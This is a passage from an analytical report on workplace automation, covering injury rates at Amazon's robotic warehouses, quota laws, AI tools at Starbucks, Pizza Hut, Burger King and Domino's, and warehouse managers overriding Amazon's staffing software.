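| Non-severe | 4.0 | 7.1 |
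| Total | 7.0 | 8.9 |

Total injuries, the measure Reveal would use, rise by 27 per cent even though severe injuries fall by 40 per cent. The total rises whenever the older warehouse has more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

But the definition probably doesn't explain all of the difference. To produce Reveal's 50 per cent gap, the older warehouse would need more than three non-severe injuries for every severe one, whereas the ratio across Amazon's American sites in 2020 was about one and a half to one. Reveal also compared plain averages for one type of warehouse, while Burtch and colleagues estimated the difference statistically, with an extra year of data.

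Workers may still be better off if robots reduce severe injuries but increase minor ones. A broken leg is worse than a sore wrist, and a robot that removes long walks and heavy lifting does some good. But a repetitive strain can last for years without causing a day's absence, and neither injury category measures how long the pain continues.

### What the comparison cannot rule out

Amazon, not the researchers, decided which warehouses got robots. Robotic sites may also be newer or busier, or have less experienced staff, and any of these differences could change the injury rate. A statistical model can adjust only for recorded differences.

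Burtch and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by looking at the busiest weeks of the year, such as the week of Amazon's Prime Day sale. They asked whether strains and sprains rose more than cuts, bruises and fractures did, and whether that extra rise was larger at robotic sites. Suppose that in a sale week an older warehouse has two more strains and one more injury of other kinds than usual, while a robotic one has six more strains and two more other injuries. The extra rise in strains is one at the older site and four at the robotic site, a difference of three. A generally more dangerous building wouldn't produce that difference, nor would a busy week that affected every site and every kind of injury alike.

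The researchers found a larger rise in strains at robotic sites during the peaks, which fits their view that a faster pace caused at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries. Other explanations are possible. Reveal quotes a June 2019 safety report that attributed the rise in injuries before Prime Day to compulsory overtime and to the 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers joining each robotic site in one region. If older sites took on fewer newcomers, inexperience could explain some of the gap.

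During the study, Amazon also changed how it handled injured workers. In August 2019 its safety director for robotic warehouses promoted a programme called "temporary light duty", which she said could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70 per cent. Injured staff who would have stayed at home got other work instead, and some tagged photos to train Amazon's machine-learning systems. The lost-time rate fell that year, but the rate of injuries needing a job restriction rose by as much.

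If robotic sites used the programme more than other sites did, part of their 40 per cent fall in severe injuries would reflect injuries being recorded as non-severe instead. Equal use would lower the severe count at all sites and leave the comparison roughly intact. The programme could have affected only the last two of the study's five years, so it is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Some injuries may never have been logged. A former safety worker said that managers at the DuPont warehouse rewarded injury-free periods with pizza parties, and that some staff worked through pain so their colleagues would not miss out on the pizza. A warehouse in Thornton, Colorado, with a high injury rate switched from one outside clinic to another. Three medical staff at the new clinic told Reveal that their directors had pressured them to avoid treatment that would make an injury recordable. The clinic's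 owner denied personally pressuring them.

Amazon executives told senators that the company began recording every injury in 2016, however minor, while other companies under-report. Amazon also disputed Reveal's use of "serious". Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) notes that the company argued that the time it gives staff to recover inflated the numbers. More careful records would make Amazon look worse than its competitors, but they could explain the gap between its robotic and non-robotic warehouses only if the robotic ones kept better records.

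### The robots and the rate

Reveal reported that pickers in older warehouses had to scan about 100 items an hour, while those at robotic sites faced targets of up to 400. At 400 an hour, a picker has nine seconds for each item instead of 36. Burtch and colleagues also analysed workers' online posts, some of which described pick rates two to three times higher at robotic sites, according to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, a summary from Greenwood's employer, George Mason University.

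Those posts expressed mixed views of working with the robots. Some called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at an older site, while others described burnout or said that they "zoned out". People who post about their employer are not a random sample of its staff, so the posts can suggest why strains rose but not how common each view was.

Amazon could fairly point out that a robotic warehouse may injure fewer people per parcel. In the invented example, injuries per worker rose by 27 per cent. If each worker also handled two and a half times as many items, injuries per item would fall by about half. A customer or an economist might see that as progress, but each picker faces a higher risk of injury.

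Amazon decided how much of the time saved on walking would go to picking extra items and how much to rest. The robots did not require the faster rate, because they can wait at a station, as they already do when a picker falls behind. The British coal studies compared two teams that used the same machinery in different ways, and Amazon could have made a similar comparison when it tested rotating workers between jobs at robotic sites in 2019. Its safety team credited the rotation with reducing injuries, and OSHA had recommended rotation and an extra rest break after inspecting a robotic warehouse in 2015. Half of the pilot sites still suspended the rotation for the week of Prime Day.

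Five of six sites suspended a trial that blocked off the highest and lowest shelves. None of the dozens of safety projects in the 2018 and 2019 documents that Reveal obtained included a proposal to lower the work rate. The projects were meant to make the work safe at the existing speed by changing the workers' movements or the shelves.

Workers took shortcuts to keep up. The former safety worker at DuPont saw them stretch on tiptoe for heavy items instead of fetching a ladder, and twist from the waist instead of squatting. When the company asked workers there why safety training did not match the job, they commonly answered that they had to work too quickly: "I am forced to either cut corners or not make rate". They knew the safe method but had given it up to meet the target. More training would not have helped much, and DuPont's survey scores did not improve after retraining.

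Amazon relaxed its production demands in 2020 so that staff could follow Covid precautions, and injuries fell sharply, according to an 18-month investigation by the US Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The committee, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, published its final report in December 2024. The change was a rough test of how reducing pressure on workers affects injuries. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's summary of the investigation, Amazon commissioned internal studies of the decline, and the study team recommended easing the pressure, but executives rejected most of the recommendations because they did not want to slow production.

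The Center's figures for Amazon's American warehouse and delivery operations show what happened next. The rates are injuries per 100 full-time workers.

| Year | Time off work | Lighter duties | Other recorded injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

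In 2021 the injury total rose by about a fifth, and nearly all of the increase came from injuries that led to lighter duties, as we would expect if pace mainly causes strains. But the pandemic changed many other things besides the work rate, including who was working and how close together they stood, so 2020 is weaker evidence than a trial that changed only the work rate.

Amazon called the Senate report "wrong on the facts" and said it relied on selective, outdated information. The company has also said that a second internal team reviewed the study linking pace to injuries and judged its findings invalid. If Amazon published both analyses, outsiders could judge which team was right.

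Surveys can record pain that is missing from injury logs. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) describes a survey of American staff in which more than two-thirds said they had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion. If those workers never reported an injury, their absences would not appear in OSHA's lost-time figures. However, workers in pain may have been more likely to respond, and a one-time survey cannot establish that the work pace caused the pain.

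### Amazon's figures and the newest data

According to Amazon's own published comparison, reported by GeekWire, its robotic sites had 15 per cent fewer recordable injuries and 18 per cent fewer lost-time injuries than its non-robotic sites in 2022. These figures conflict with Reveal's, and a difference in definitions cannot explain the conflict, because recordable injuries include those that lead to lighter duties.

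Robotic sites may have improved after 2020. By then Amazon was using software to shift more work to a comfortable height, roughly what the suspended shelf trial had attempted by hand. The choice of comparison sites could matter as much. Reveal compared only warehouses that ship small and medium-sized goods. If Amazon's non-robotic group includes buildings where people lift furniture, robotic sites could appear safer even if the robots added to injuries. Rates for matched sites, with lighter-duty cases listed separately, would do much to settle the question.

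The measured fall in Amazon's injury rate depends heavily on the starting year. The Strategic Organizing Center measures from 2020, the last full year before Amazon promised to halve the rate, and finds a fall of only 10 per cent by 2024. But production was relaxed in 2020, so the starting point was unusually low. Measured from 2021, the fall is about 24 per cent. Amazon measures from 2019, and reports that by 2025 its worldwide recordable rate had fallen by 43 per cent and its lost-time rate by 70 per cent.

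Between 2020 and 2024, Amazon's lost-time injury rate in the United States fell by more than half, but its rate of injuries leading to lighter duties rose by about a third. The combined rate fell only from 5.9 to 5.7, and the lost-time rate alone leaves out most of these injuries. Some of the improvement in the lost-time rate may be real, since workers on lighter duties keep their normal pay and may be less badly hurt than those who stay at home.

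The 2025 figures for American warehouses are more encouraging. Amazon reports that the recordable rate fell by 16 per cent in a year while the lost-time rate stayed flat. Lost-time cases are part of the recordable total, so the fall must have come from lighter-duty and other cases. Moving people from sick leave to lighter duties could not have caused it. Either fewer people were hurt or a smaller share of injuries was recorded. The figures do not separate robotic warehouses from others, so they don't show whether the gap that Burtch and colleagues found has closed.

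Comparisons with the rest of the industry also depend on the injury category. By the Center's count, Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. Lighter-duty cases more than account for that gap, at 4.9 against 1.6, while Amazon's lost-time rate was lower than its competitors'. A company that offers lighter duties more readily would show this pattern, but its combined rate would be nearly twice as high only if it also had more injuries or recorded more of them.

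Amazon compares its injury rates with averages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For its 2024 results, it chose the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees. The Center objects that Amazon employs 79 per cent of the people who work in such warehouses, so the average largely reflects Amazon's own injury rates.

Injuries still rise during sales events. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day in 2024, about a third more than in the week before. These counts are not adjusted for hours worked, and part of the rise reflects extra hours. Lengthening every shift from ten hours to twelve would add 20 per cent to hours worked, so extra staff or a higher risk per hour must account for the rest of the rise. Reveal calculated injury rates for 2019 and found that they were highest in the weeks of Prime Day and Cyber Monday.

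### Rates that workers cannot see, and the laws on quotas

Amazon tells its staff that they may slow down or stop work if something does not feel safe. That permission is less useful to a picker if pauses count against her, and she may have no way to find out whether they do. Warehouse workers interviewed by Fairwork, a research project that assesses working conditions, said they could not see how their work rate was calculated.

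A target rate that depends on colleagues' speed is especially hard to predict. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest 5 per cent of its 200 pickers each week, so ten people get a warning however fast everybody works. A picker who keeps last month's pace while the others speed up by 10 per cent may now be among the ten, because the pace needed to avoid a warning has risen without anyone deciding to raise it.

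A California law that took effect in 2022 requires employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse, or 1,000 across the state, to give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to her and the possible penalties for missing it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents her from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. She can ask for her own speed data for the past 90 days. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

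New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in force since June 2023, works in much the same way. It also lets a worker ask for combined speed data on colleagues who do similar jobs at her site. In the example of the 200 pickers, her own record would show how fast she had worked but not why she had received a warning. She would need her colleagues' figures to see that the group's pace had changed.

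Neither quota law sets a maximum rate. An employer can demand 400 items an hour as long as it puts the number in writing and workers can still take their breaks and work safely. Proving that a document is missing is much easier than proving that a particular speed prevents safe work, which is difficult because strains build up over months and people differ in how much they can bear.

That may be why California's best-known case was about disclosure. In June 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon for about 59,000 violations at two warehouses, saying it had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed. It said that it had no fixed quotas and judged people over time against the performance of their whole site. The Commissioner replied that the law existed to prevent systems like this. If Amazon's argument succeeded, an employer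 could avoid the duty to disclose a target by using one that changes.

Under California's law, an injury rate at least 1.5 times the industry average can also prompt an investigation of a site. Including Amazon in that average raises the threshold. On the national figures in the Center's report, warehouses average 4.8 injuries per 100 workers, which puts the threshold at 7.2, above the 2024 average of 6.2 at Amazon's warehouses. Without Amazon, the industry average would be 3.7 and the threshold about 5.6, which Amazon's average would exceed. A threshold based on reported injuries gives employers another reason not to report them.

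A drop in injuries after a quota law takes effect would not be enough to show that the law caused it. At Amazon's warehouse in Schodack, New York, injuries that led to missed work or a job transfer fell from 19.8 per 100 workers in 2021 to 17.9 in 2022, before the state's quota law took effect in 2023, according to *Fighting for Safe Work*, a report by the workers' rights group NELP. A fair test would compare New York's warehouses with similar ones in states without a quota law, and would track both injuries and the rates workers had to meet.

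## Case reports from restaurant kitchens and coffee shops

Press interviews and court papers can show what workers did differently and why, details that injury records mostly omit. A supervisor can describe moving stock so that a camera could count it, but her account doesn't show how many other shops did the same.

Failures are also more likely than successes to become news. Suppose 100 restaurant chains install AI systems and 20 fail. If journalists write about half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, they publish ten stories of failure and four of success. A reader would think that most of the systems fail, when four in five work. Vendors publish successes too, but they pick their happiest customers. Journalists and vendors will probably both pass over a system that works passably and annoys nobody.

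### Starbucks' stock count

In September 2025 Starbucks introduced an app called Automated Counting across its North American coffee shops. A barista held a tablet up to the shelves of milk, syrup and other drink ingredients, and the app counted them using a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Cunningham reports for Reuters that Starbucks expected the app to be faster and more accurate than counting by hand. Despite years of testing, the app often confused similar kinds of milk or missed items. In a video Starbucks released at the launch, it missed a bottle of peppermint syrup but counted the bottles next to it.

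*Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Shoreline, Washington, as saying that the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time". He also said that stores had to spend a lot of time rearranging their storerooms for it.

The hypothetical shelf scanner worked better as staff tidied for it, so Addison's account needs another explanation. New packaging may have caused the app to make errors, or busy staff may have gradually stopped keeping the shelves in the arrangement it needed. Addison may also have spotted more errors as he learned where to look. Comparing regular hand counts with the app's counts would help separate these explanations.

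The miscounts mattered because they affected deliveries. Suppose a shop wants twelve bottles of vanilla syrup and has four. If the app counts nine, the shop receives three more and may run out. If the app counts one, the shop receives eleven and has to find room for the extra bottles. In Rogelberg's paraphrase, Addison blamed both overcounts and undercounts for shortages, although an undercount would normally cause a surplus.

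The app took up staff time and inconvenienced any customer whose drink was unavailable. Investors may have seen only the savings. About a month before Starbucks dropped the app, analysts at the research firm Morningstar predicted that technology that saved labour hours would improve margins, and gave AI inventory tracking as an example. Such a forecast is too optimistic if it includes the minutes saved on counting but leaves out the hours spent moving shelves.

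On 18 May 2026 Starbucks told staff in an internal newsletter that it was retiring the app that day and that they would count milk and drink ingredients the same way as other stock. The company said it wanted one method of counting in all its shops and was working towards daily deliveries. In February it had told Reuters that the app was improving product availability. That may be true, but Starbucks was also repairing its supply chain. In early 2024 fewer than a third of deliveries to its distribution centres arrived complete and on time, according to The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*. NomadGo, which supplied the app, said that it was "continuously learning from customer and user feedback".

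Starbucks also sent reporters some comments from baristas. In their news accounts, Rogelberg took the comments to mean that the app had improved stock-taking, while Cunningham took them as praise for the decision to end it. The one comment that both quote fits Cunningham's reading better. In it, a barista thanks the company for discontinuing the app and calls the idea great but the execution difficult. Starbucks chose which comments to share, so they are weak evidence of what most baristas thought.

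The staff adapted their work to the app, but there is no sign that they changed their idea of a correct count. Anybody could see a bottle that the app had missed, so its errors were easy to catch, though the company took nine months to act. Starbucks still uses other AI tools, including Green Dot Assist, which gives baristas recipes and helps them fix machines, and Smart Queue, which decides the sequence of orders. These may be working well without attracting attention. But Smart Queue's errors would be harder to see, because a barista has nothing physical to check the sequence against.

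### Dragontail and the waiting drivers

Dragontail is AI software that connects a restaurant's kitchen, its tills and outside delivery companies. Yum Brands, which then owned Pizza Hut, bought the software's developer in 2021. In May 2026 Chaac Pizza Northeast, which runs about 111 Pizza Hut restaurants in the north-eastern United States, sued Pizza Hut for at least $100 million over the requirement to use Dragontail. Pizza Hut denies the claims.

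Chaac Pizza Northeast's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026) alleges that Dragontail changed how deliveries worked. Chaac has no drivers of its own and relies on DoorDash, whose drivers choose which orders to accept. Before Dragontail, a restaurant manager typed each order into a DoorDash tablet and could keep drivers with low ratings from collecting it. A driver would pick up one order and leave. Dragontail let DoorDash see when each pizza went into the oven and when the next orders would be ready. Drivers then allegedly waited up to 15 minutes to take several orders at once. They could also allegedly see which customers had tipped badly or planned to pay in cash, and often left those orders for somebody else.

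An invented example shows why a driver might wait for a second order. Two neighbours live ten minutes from the restaurant, and their pizzas are ready at 6.00 and 6.12. Delivering them separately takes 40 minutes of driving. If the driver waits for the second pizza, she drives for only 20 minutes and returns by about 6.32, but the first pizza sits on the rack for 12 minutes. She would have no reason to wait if she didn't know the second order was coming.

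Pizza Hut measures "rack time", from when a pizza leaves the oven rack until it leaves the building, and "delivery time", from the order to the customer's door. The table lists Chaac's alleged figures beside the minimum standards that the petition quotes from Pizza Hut's manual.

| Measure | Before Dragontail (alleged) | After Dragontail (alleged) | Pizza Hut's minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
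| Rack time | Under 5 minutes | Up to 20 minutes | Under 5 minutes for 55% of orders |
| Delivery time | 30 minutes | More than 45 minutes | Over 45 minutes for no more than 20% of orders |
| Orders delivered within 30 minutes | More than 90% | About 50% | 40% |
| Annual sales growth, New York City | 10.19% | −9.78% | None |

The rack times are a usual figure and a worst case, so comparing them exaggerates the typical change. The fall from 90 to 50 per cent of orders delivered within half an hour is more informative. It would be serious if accurate, though 50 per cent still meets Pizza Hut's minimum. The petition doesn't give the share of orders that missed the other two standards.

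Chaac also reports that sales in Maryland and Washington rose by 14.33 per cent in the 36 months before the rollout and fell by 1.1 per cent after it. If that rise covers all three years together, it amounts to about 4.6 per cent a year, so the reversal is smaller than it first looks.

It is harder to tell whether Dragontail caused the decline. Chaac Pizza Northeast calls the software the only significant change in its business, but in the same petition it complains that Pizza Hut replaced Chaac's own DoorDash contract with a national one, which allegedly left Chaac less able to manage drivers or communicate with them. The software reached Chaac's states at different times, so if deliveries slowed in each state just after its own rollout, that would point to Dragontail. But Chaac also says that sales fell sharply in all of its markets in the third quarter of 2024, which may point to something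 the states shared, such as the contract.

Pizza Hut's general troubles are a less likely explanation. Restaurant Dive notes that the chain's same-store sales had been falling since late 2023. But Chaac's New York sales fell by about 10 per cent in 2025, compared with about 1 per cent for the whole chain.

If Chaac's account is right, the company lost money and some customers got cold pizza, while drivers saved time and fuel. Rogelberg (2026), in *Pizza Hut franchisee claims $100 million losses from ‘cascading operational breakdowns’*, suggests that the gig workers had recovered some autonomy. They used the software's information for their own benefit rather than adapting to its demands. Restaurant managers did have to adapt, because they no longer chose who could collect an order. A manager who saw a pizza going cold therefore had fewer ways to respond.

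The managers' knowledge may also not have spread beyond their shops. Drivers standing beside a full rack are easy to notice, yet Chaac says it only recently worked out that Dragontail was causing its sales to fall.

Restaurant Business' *Franchisee files lawsuit against Pizza Hut over mandatory tech* reports that Yum's executives had credited Dragontail with improving delivery and customer satisfaction. Nearly 1,500 Pizza Hut restaurants in ten countries already used Dragontail when Yum agreed to buy it, according to PPC Land (2026). The franchisee, Chaac, argues that Dragontail was meant for restaurants that have their own drivers and use DoorDash only as a backup. Both sides could therefore be right about different restaurants. Similarly, the same coal-cutting machinery produced different results when miners were organised differently.

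Food On Demand reports that Pizza Hut broadly denied the allegations in a court filing on 8 June. Ryan Palmer, a franchise lawyer interviewed by the publication, expects any precedent to concern how a chain introduces new technology, including training and timing, and not whether the chain may require that technology. The Texas Business Court's *Opinions* page lists no opinion in the case up to 19 November 2026, but a private settlement would not appear there, so the suit may have ended. Yum has since sold Pizza Hut to the investment firm LongRange Capital, according to Chain Store Age's *Done Deal*.

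### Friendliness by keyword

Burger King's AI assistant, Patty, talks to restaurant staff through their headsets. It can recite a recipe or tell the manager that the drinks machine is low on Diet Coke. It can also detect when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and report this to managers. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reports that the chain was testing Patty in 500 American restaurants in February and planned to offer the wider system to all its American restaurants later in the year.

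The company told Durbin that Patty was a coaching tool and was "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts." It called the key words one of many signals and said hospitality was "fundamentally human". By May, according to Business News Orange County (2026), the system could compare whole restaurants by a "friendliness" score that drew on how often staff thanked customers.

A count of polite words can miss good service. When a customer returns to the drive-through window with the wrong meal, one worker might remake it at once, carry it out to his car and joke with his children. Another worker who says "thank you" and "please" while sending him to the back of the queue would raise the score more.

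The measure could then gradually change what staff think good service is, as the essay program changed the teacher's standard. A manager whose restaurant ranks near the bottom might ask the team to say "thank you" more often, and the restaurant would rise in the rankings even if customers were no happier. The manager would praise the staff who say the words most, and those staff would train the next recruits. After a year, a trainer might hear a warm conversation without the key words and correct it.

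That sequence is a prediction. Durbin's report quotes the company but no restaurant workers, so it offers no evidence that anyone has started talking differently. Burger King could test for the problem by comparing the friendliness scores with customers' complaints and with ratings from people who hadn't seen the scores. If the scores rose but the ratings didn't, staff would probably be learning how to score well without becoming friendlier.

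A score for the whole restaurant puts less pressure on each worker than a personal one. But Burger King says Patty gives managers real-time information, and on a quiet afternoon a manager may know who is wearing the drive-through headset. Individual scoring is also technically possible. Chang (2024), in *Tech@Work*, describes a system called Riley, which KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen had begun using to record how often employees offered customers a larger size. Its maker advertised individual performance scores. Burger King's promise therefore depends on how it chooses to use Patty, and workers would have to rely on the company to keep it.

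### A driving score with a pass mark

Some fast-food restaurants already score individual workers. For *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, a November report for the news outlet Capital & Main, Waite (2026) interviewed Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas. The store asked its drivers to keep an app open on their phones throughout each shift. The app uses GPS and AI technology from Drivosity to score every trip from 0 to 100, based on speed, acceleration, braking and cornering. A leaderboard in the store shows everyone's results.

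Kearney said drivers had to keep their score above 85. Managers write up anyone who falls below that and eventually lock them out of the Domino's system, so "Drivosity can effectively fire people". Domino's and Drivosity did not respond to Waite's requests for comment.

A driving score has a reasonable purpose. Repeated hard braking can be a sign that someone follows other cars too closely, and a penalty for speeding may protect drivers from pressure to deliver faster. But hard braking can also prevent a crash. Kearney said the app takes points off for stopping suddenly to avoid a collision and for accelerating hard to join a motorway. A driver who knows this has a reason to brake too gently in an emergency. Kearney described that pressure but did not report a crash caused by it.

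The effect of one emergency stop depends on how the store combines the scores. If a driver scores 90 on most trips and 40 on the trip with the stop, her average is 80 over five trips, which is below the pass mark, but about 88 over 21 trips. A store could also let a manager remove the bad trip after hearing what happened. This would take little effort and let the store keep the score's benefits without punishing a driver for avoiding an accident.

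Kearney is also a "driver captain" who has to write up colleagues with low scores, despite believing that the app misunderstands many of the situations behind them. The procedure requires these warnings even when someone close to the work recognises a likely error. This is the clearest example among these cases of a system's output becoming the default, though it rests on one worker's account of one store.

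Drivosity also sells a feature called HustleTime, which times how long a driver takes to walk to the car, hand over the pizza and walk back. Stores can turn the times into a competition. In the company's promotional videos, franchise owners and managers at Domino's and Papa John's praise HustleTime's ability to track workers to the second. These testimonials are also case reports, but they come from people who receive the data and don't have to hurry themselves.

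Drivers could contest a score more easily if they knew how the software calculated it, but Wilkins (2026), in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, reports that employees find the explanation inadequate. A driving score is also harder to dispute than a stock count, because a barista can point to a bottle the counter missed, while nobody else in the store saw the driver brake.

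### The robot at the fryer

Flippy, a robotic arm made by Miso Robotics, started out flipping burgers in 2017 and later moved to the fryer. Its third version can fry and portion more than 40 menu items. Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, says the robot works twice as fast as a person, costs a restaurant about $5,000 a month and spares staff a messy and sometimes dangerous job.

Miso also says that the latest version reduces staff's interactions with the machinery by 90 per cent. If the comparison is with earlier Flippys, cooks must have had to attend to those fairly often. The figure doesn't show how much time staff save, because one blocked basket could take longer to deal with than ten routine taps on a screen.

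The rest of the kitchen may change more. If a robot fries twice as much food, somebody has to pack and serve the extra orders. Restaurant kitchens are cramped, so staff may also lose time walking around the machine. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet your new robot fry cooks*, quotes the management professor Ajay Agrawal, who thinks the winners will "redesign the restaurant around the capability of the robot" and give people other work. Economists make the same argument for reorganising a whole business around new technology. The argument leaves open whether a cook's other work would be safer and more interesting, or just the tasks the robot can't do.

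Rogelberg's article quotes Miso's chief executive and several economists but no cook who has worked beside Flippy, so it is much better evidence about the business than about how the job changed. Restaurants seem to have been cautious. Miso had 14 Flippys in use at the end of 2025, down from 17 two years earlier, and its partnerships with CaliBurger and Panera had ended. Hull says that demand is "massive" and that Flippy's third version is the first the company designed to expand.

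Rebuilding a restaurant kitchen for a robot is also riskier than moving the syrup in a coffee shop. Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan that prepared dishes with a robotic arm, closed within a year of opening. Its owners reopened it as a sandwich shop that relied more on people.

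## Company documents and laws on overruling the software

Kearney, the driver captain at Domino's, could doubt the app's scores but could not act on those doubts. Human oversight depends on being able to act, because watching and understanding a system don't change its results unless somebody corrects, overrules or stops it. An override is also the part of oversight most likely to leave a record, since software can log the time, the person and the rejected recommendation, but not unspoken doubts.

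An employer may see the same log as evidence of inconsistent decisions. If two managers get the same recommendation in the same conditions and only one follows it, one of them has probably made the worse choice, and such inconsistency hurts a company with hundreds of sites every day. Its engineers also complain that they can't tell how well a plan works if nobody carries it out.

### Amazon's staffing software

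Amazon is testing software called Full Facility Load Balancing to decide where in a warehouse people should work. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time*, summarises a June report by Business Insider, whose reporters had seen internal documents. About every three minutes, the software compares staffing with the flow of parcels and flags people to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. The pilot concentrated on loading parcels into outbound carts. Amazon aimed to extend the software within the year to all its robotic fulfilment centres in North America.

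The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, roughly the cost of employing a warehouse worker, so almost all of the saving seems to come from hours Amazon would no longer pay for. A manager who keeps a spare person at a station reduces that saving, whether or not she turns out to need them. Amazon disputes both figures and says they come from hypothetical models.

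By July some managers were ignoring the software's recommendations, asking engineers to turn the automation off or finding other ways round it, according to internal messages described in IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of a second Business Insider report. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, which makes the software's plan binding, one warehouse manager asked colleagues to switch it off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager paused it within minutes.

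The managers complained in writing that the software cut staff after a brief dip in parcels, took people away from urgent work and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers. Some workers could not accept a new task while different systems synchronised. One manager reported that parcels were going round the building repeatedly instead of leaving on the first pass.

Amazon wrote in its planning documents that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. It planned to track managers' changes more closely and then limit how far they could depart from the software's plan. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes the documents as saying, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." One of Amazon's measures of success for the year was fewer interventions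 by managers in staffing.

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its July story was wrong. Amazon said it was running a small pilot at a few American warehouses, that managers still made the staffing decisions, and that the software only gave them better information. It said the quotations came from an early planning document and the messages were the views of a handful of managers, in a channel it had set up to collect criticism. It also said the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

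That reply and the documents could both be accurate, since managers could have the final say in July and lose it by December. But a plan is weak evidence of what a company later does, and neither Business Insider report shows that enforcement went beyond tests. The messages are better evidence of practice, though managers who liked the software had less reason to post in a channel for complaints.

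A manager may be able to reject the plan, but the reports contain no indication that the worker whom the software flags to move can also reject it.

### What managers know and what they hide

The managers' best argument is that they can observe things the software can't detect. One manager asked whether the software understood that a tall man weighing 250 pounds was much better at catching up on a backlog than a 67-year-old woman weighing under 100 pounds. The software may well have treated the two as interchangeable. But the remark also shows that local knowledge can include guesses based on age and size, and the woman might be faster than the manager assumes.

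The complaint about brief dips has a statistical basis. Suppose parcels reach a station at random, at an average of 20 a minute. The average count over 15 minutes is 300, and it will typically vary by about 17, or 6 per cent. Over three minutes the average is 60, and the count will typically vary by about eight, or 13 per cent. Software that measured demand over only the latest three minutes would therefore pick up about twice as much random variation in percentage terms, and might move people when underlying demand hadn't changed. Using a longer average would help, but the software would react later to a real change. A manager who can see three lorries in the yard can expect more parcels without waiting for the average to change.

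In one planning document, Amazon gave its best argument for making managers follow the software, writing that it could not really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. Suppose the software recommends 20 people for a loading area, the manager keeps 24, and every parcel leaves on time. Nobody learns whether 20 would have been enough. If managers do this at every site, the results would look much the same whether the software was excellent or useless.

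Engineers can still check part of the software's staffing plan when a manager overrides it. The plan depends on a forecast of how many parcels will arrive, which they can compare with the number that do arrive. Overrides can even help. If a manager refuses to release four people because she expects a rush, engineers can check over the next half hour whether it came. But Amazon cannot observe how the loading area would have coped without those four people.

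Some managers were also protecting themselves. Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses kept more staff than they needed, hid hours by editing time records and exploited loopholes in the system. A manager has good reason to do this if her superiors are more likely to notice a late lorry than an idle worker. The workers on her shift may also welcome the extra staff, because having more people slows the pace for everybody, and injury researchers have linked pace to injuries.

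Hiding hours is worse for oversight than openly rejecting a recommendation, because engineers can see from an open override that somebody disagreed, whereas an edited time record leads them to believe that 20 people did work that actually took 24. The next plan may then be too lean, which will give the manager more reason to hide hours. The invented claims handler who re-entered damage codes created a similar problem, although she was trying to pay a claimant correctly.

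Amazon's chosen measure doesn't show whether an override was good or bad. Suppose managers reject 30 recommendations in a week, each time keeping two people for an extra hour. In 20 cases, the rush comes and the extra people prevent a delay. In the other ten, they have nothing to do. If the company enforces the recommendations, it saves 60 hours of work and interventions fall from 30 to zero, which looks like complete success. The 20 delays then appear in someone else's figures, unless the remaining staff prevent them by working faster, which may not be recorded anywhere.

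A fairer test would make the software's plan binding on some shifts, chosen at random, and advisory on the others. Managers would need to be able to stop the plan for safety reasons on every shift. Amazon could then compare late parcels, paid hours, time spent walking between stations and injuries. The test would address the engineers' complaint without assuming that the managers are wrong. Requiring every site to follow the software would make that assumption, and Amazon could no longer find out what its managers would have done better.

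### When Amazon let AutoFlow fail

From about 2014, Amazon flew to Seattle staff who planned warehouse shifts on spreadsheets, and engineers there turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. According to a 2021 article in Bloomberg Businessweek, early versions recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

In spring 2019 Amazon told managers at its warehouse in Kent, Washington, to rely on AutoFlow, which updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. They could step in only if they saw something go wrong. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, described the message as "let the train run into the wall" so that others could learn from the crash. He believed his own team would have done better than the software and found the instruction hard to accept.

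At first, AutoFlow sent people to new stations after modest changes in demand, then sent them back a couple of hours later. It improved over time, and Amazon later stopped basing a troubleshooter at each warehouse and had staff in Tempe, Arizona, monitor several sites at once.

This supports Amazon's position. Some errors become visible only when people stop preventing them, and a manager who quietly fixes every bad plan can leave a program's faults uncorrected for years. Amazon also told its managers what it was doing, so Shobe knew that a poor shift was part of the experiment. But Bloomberg Businessweek gives no figures for the improvement, and its main witness had become the warehouse's general manager by the time he spoke.

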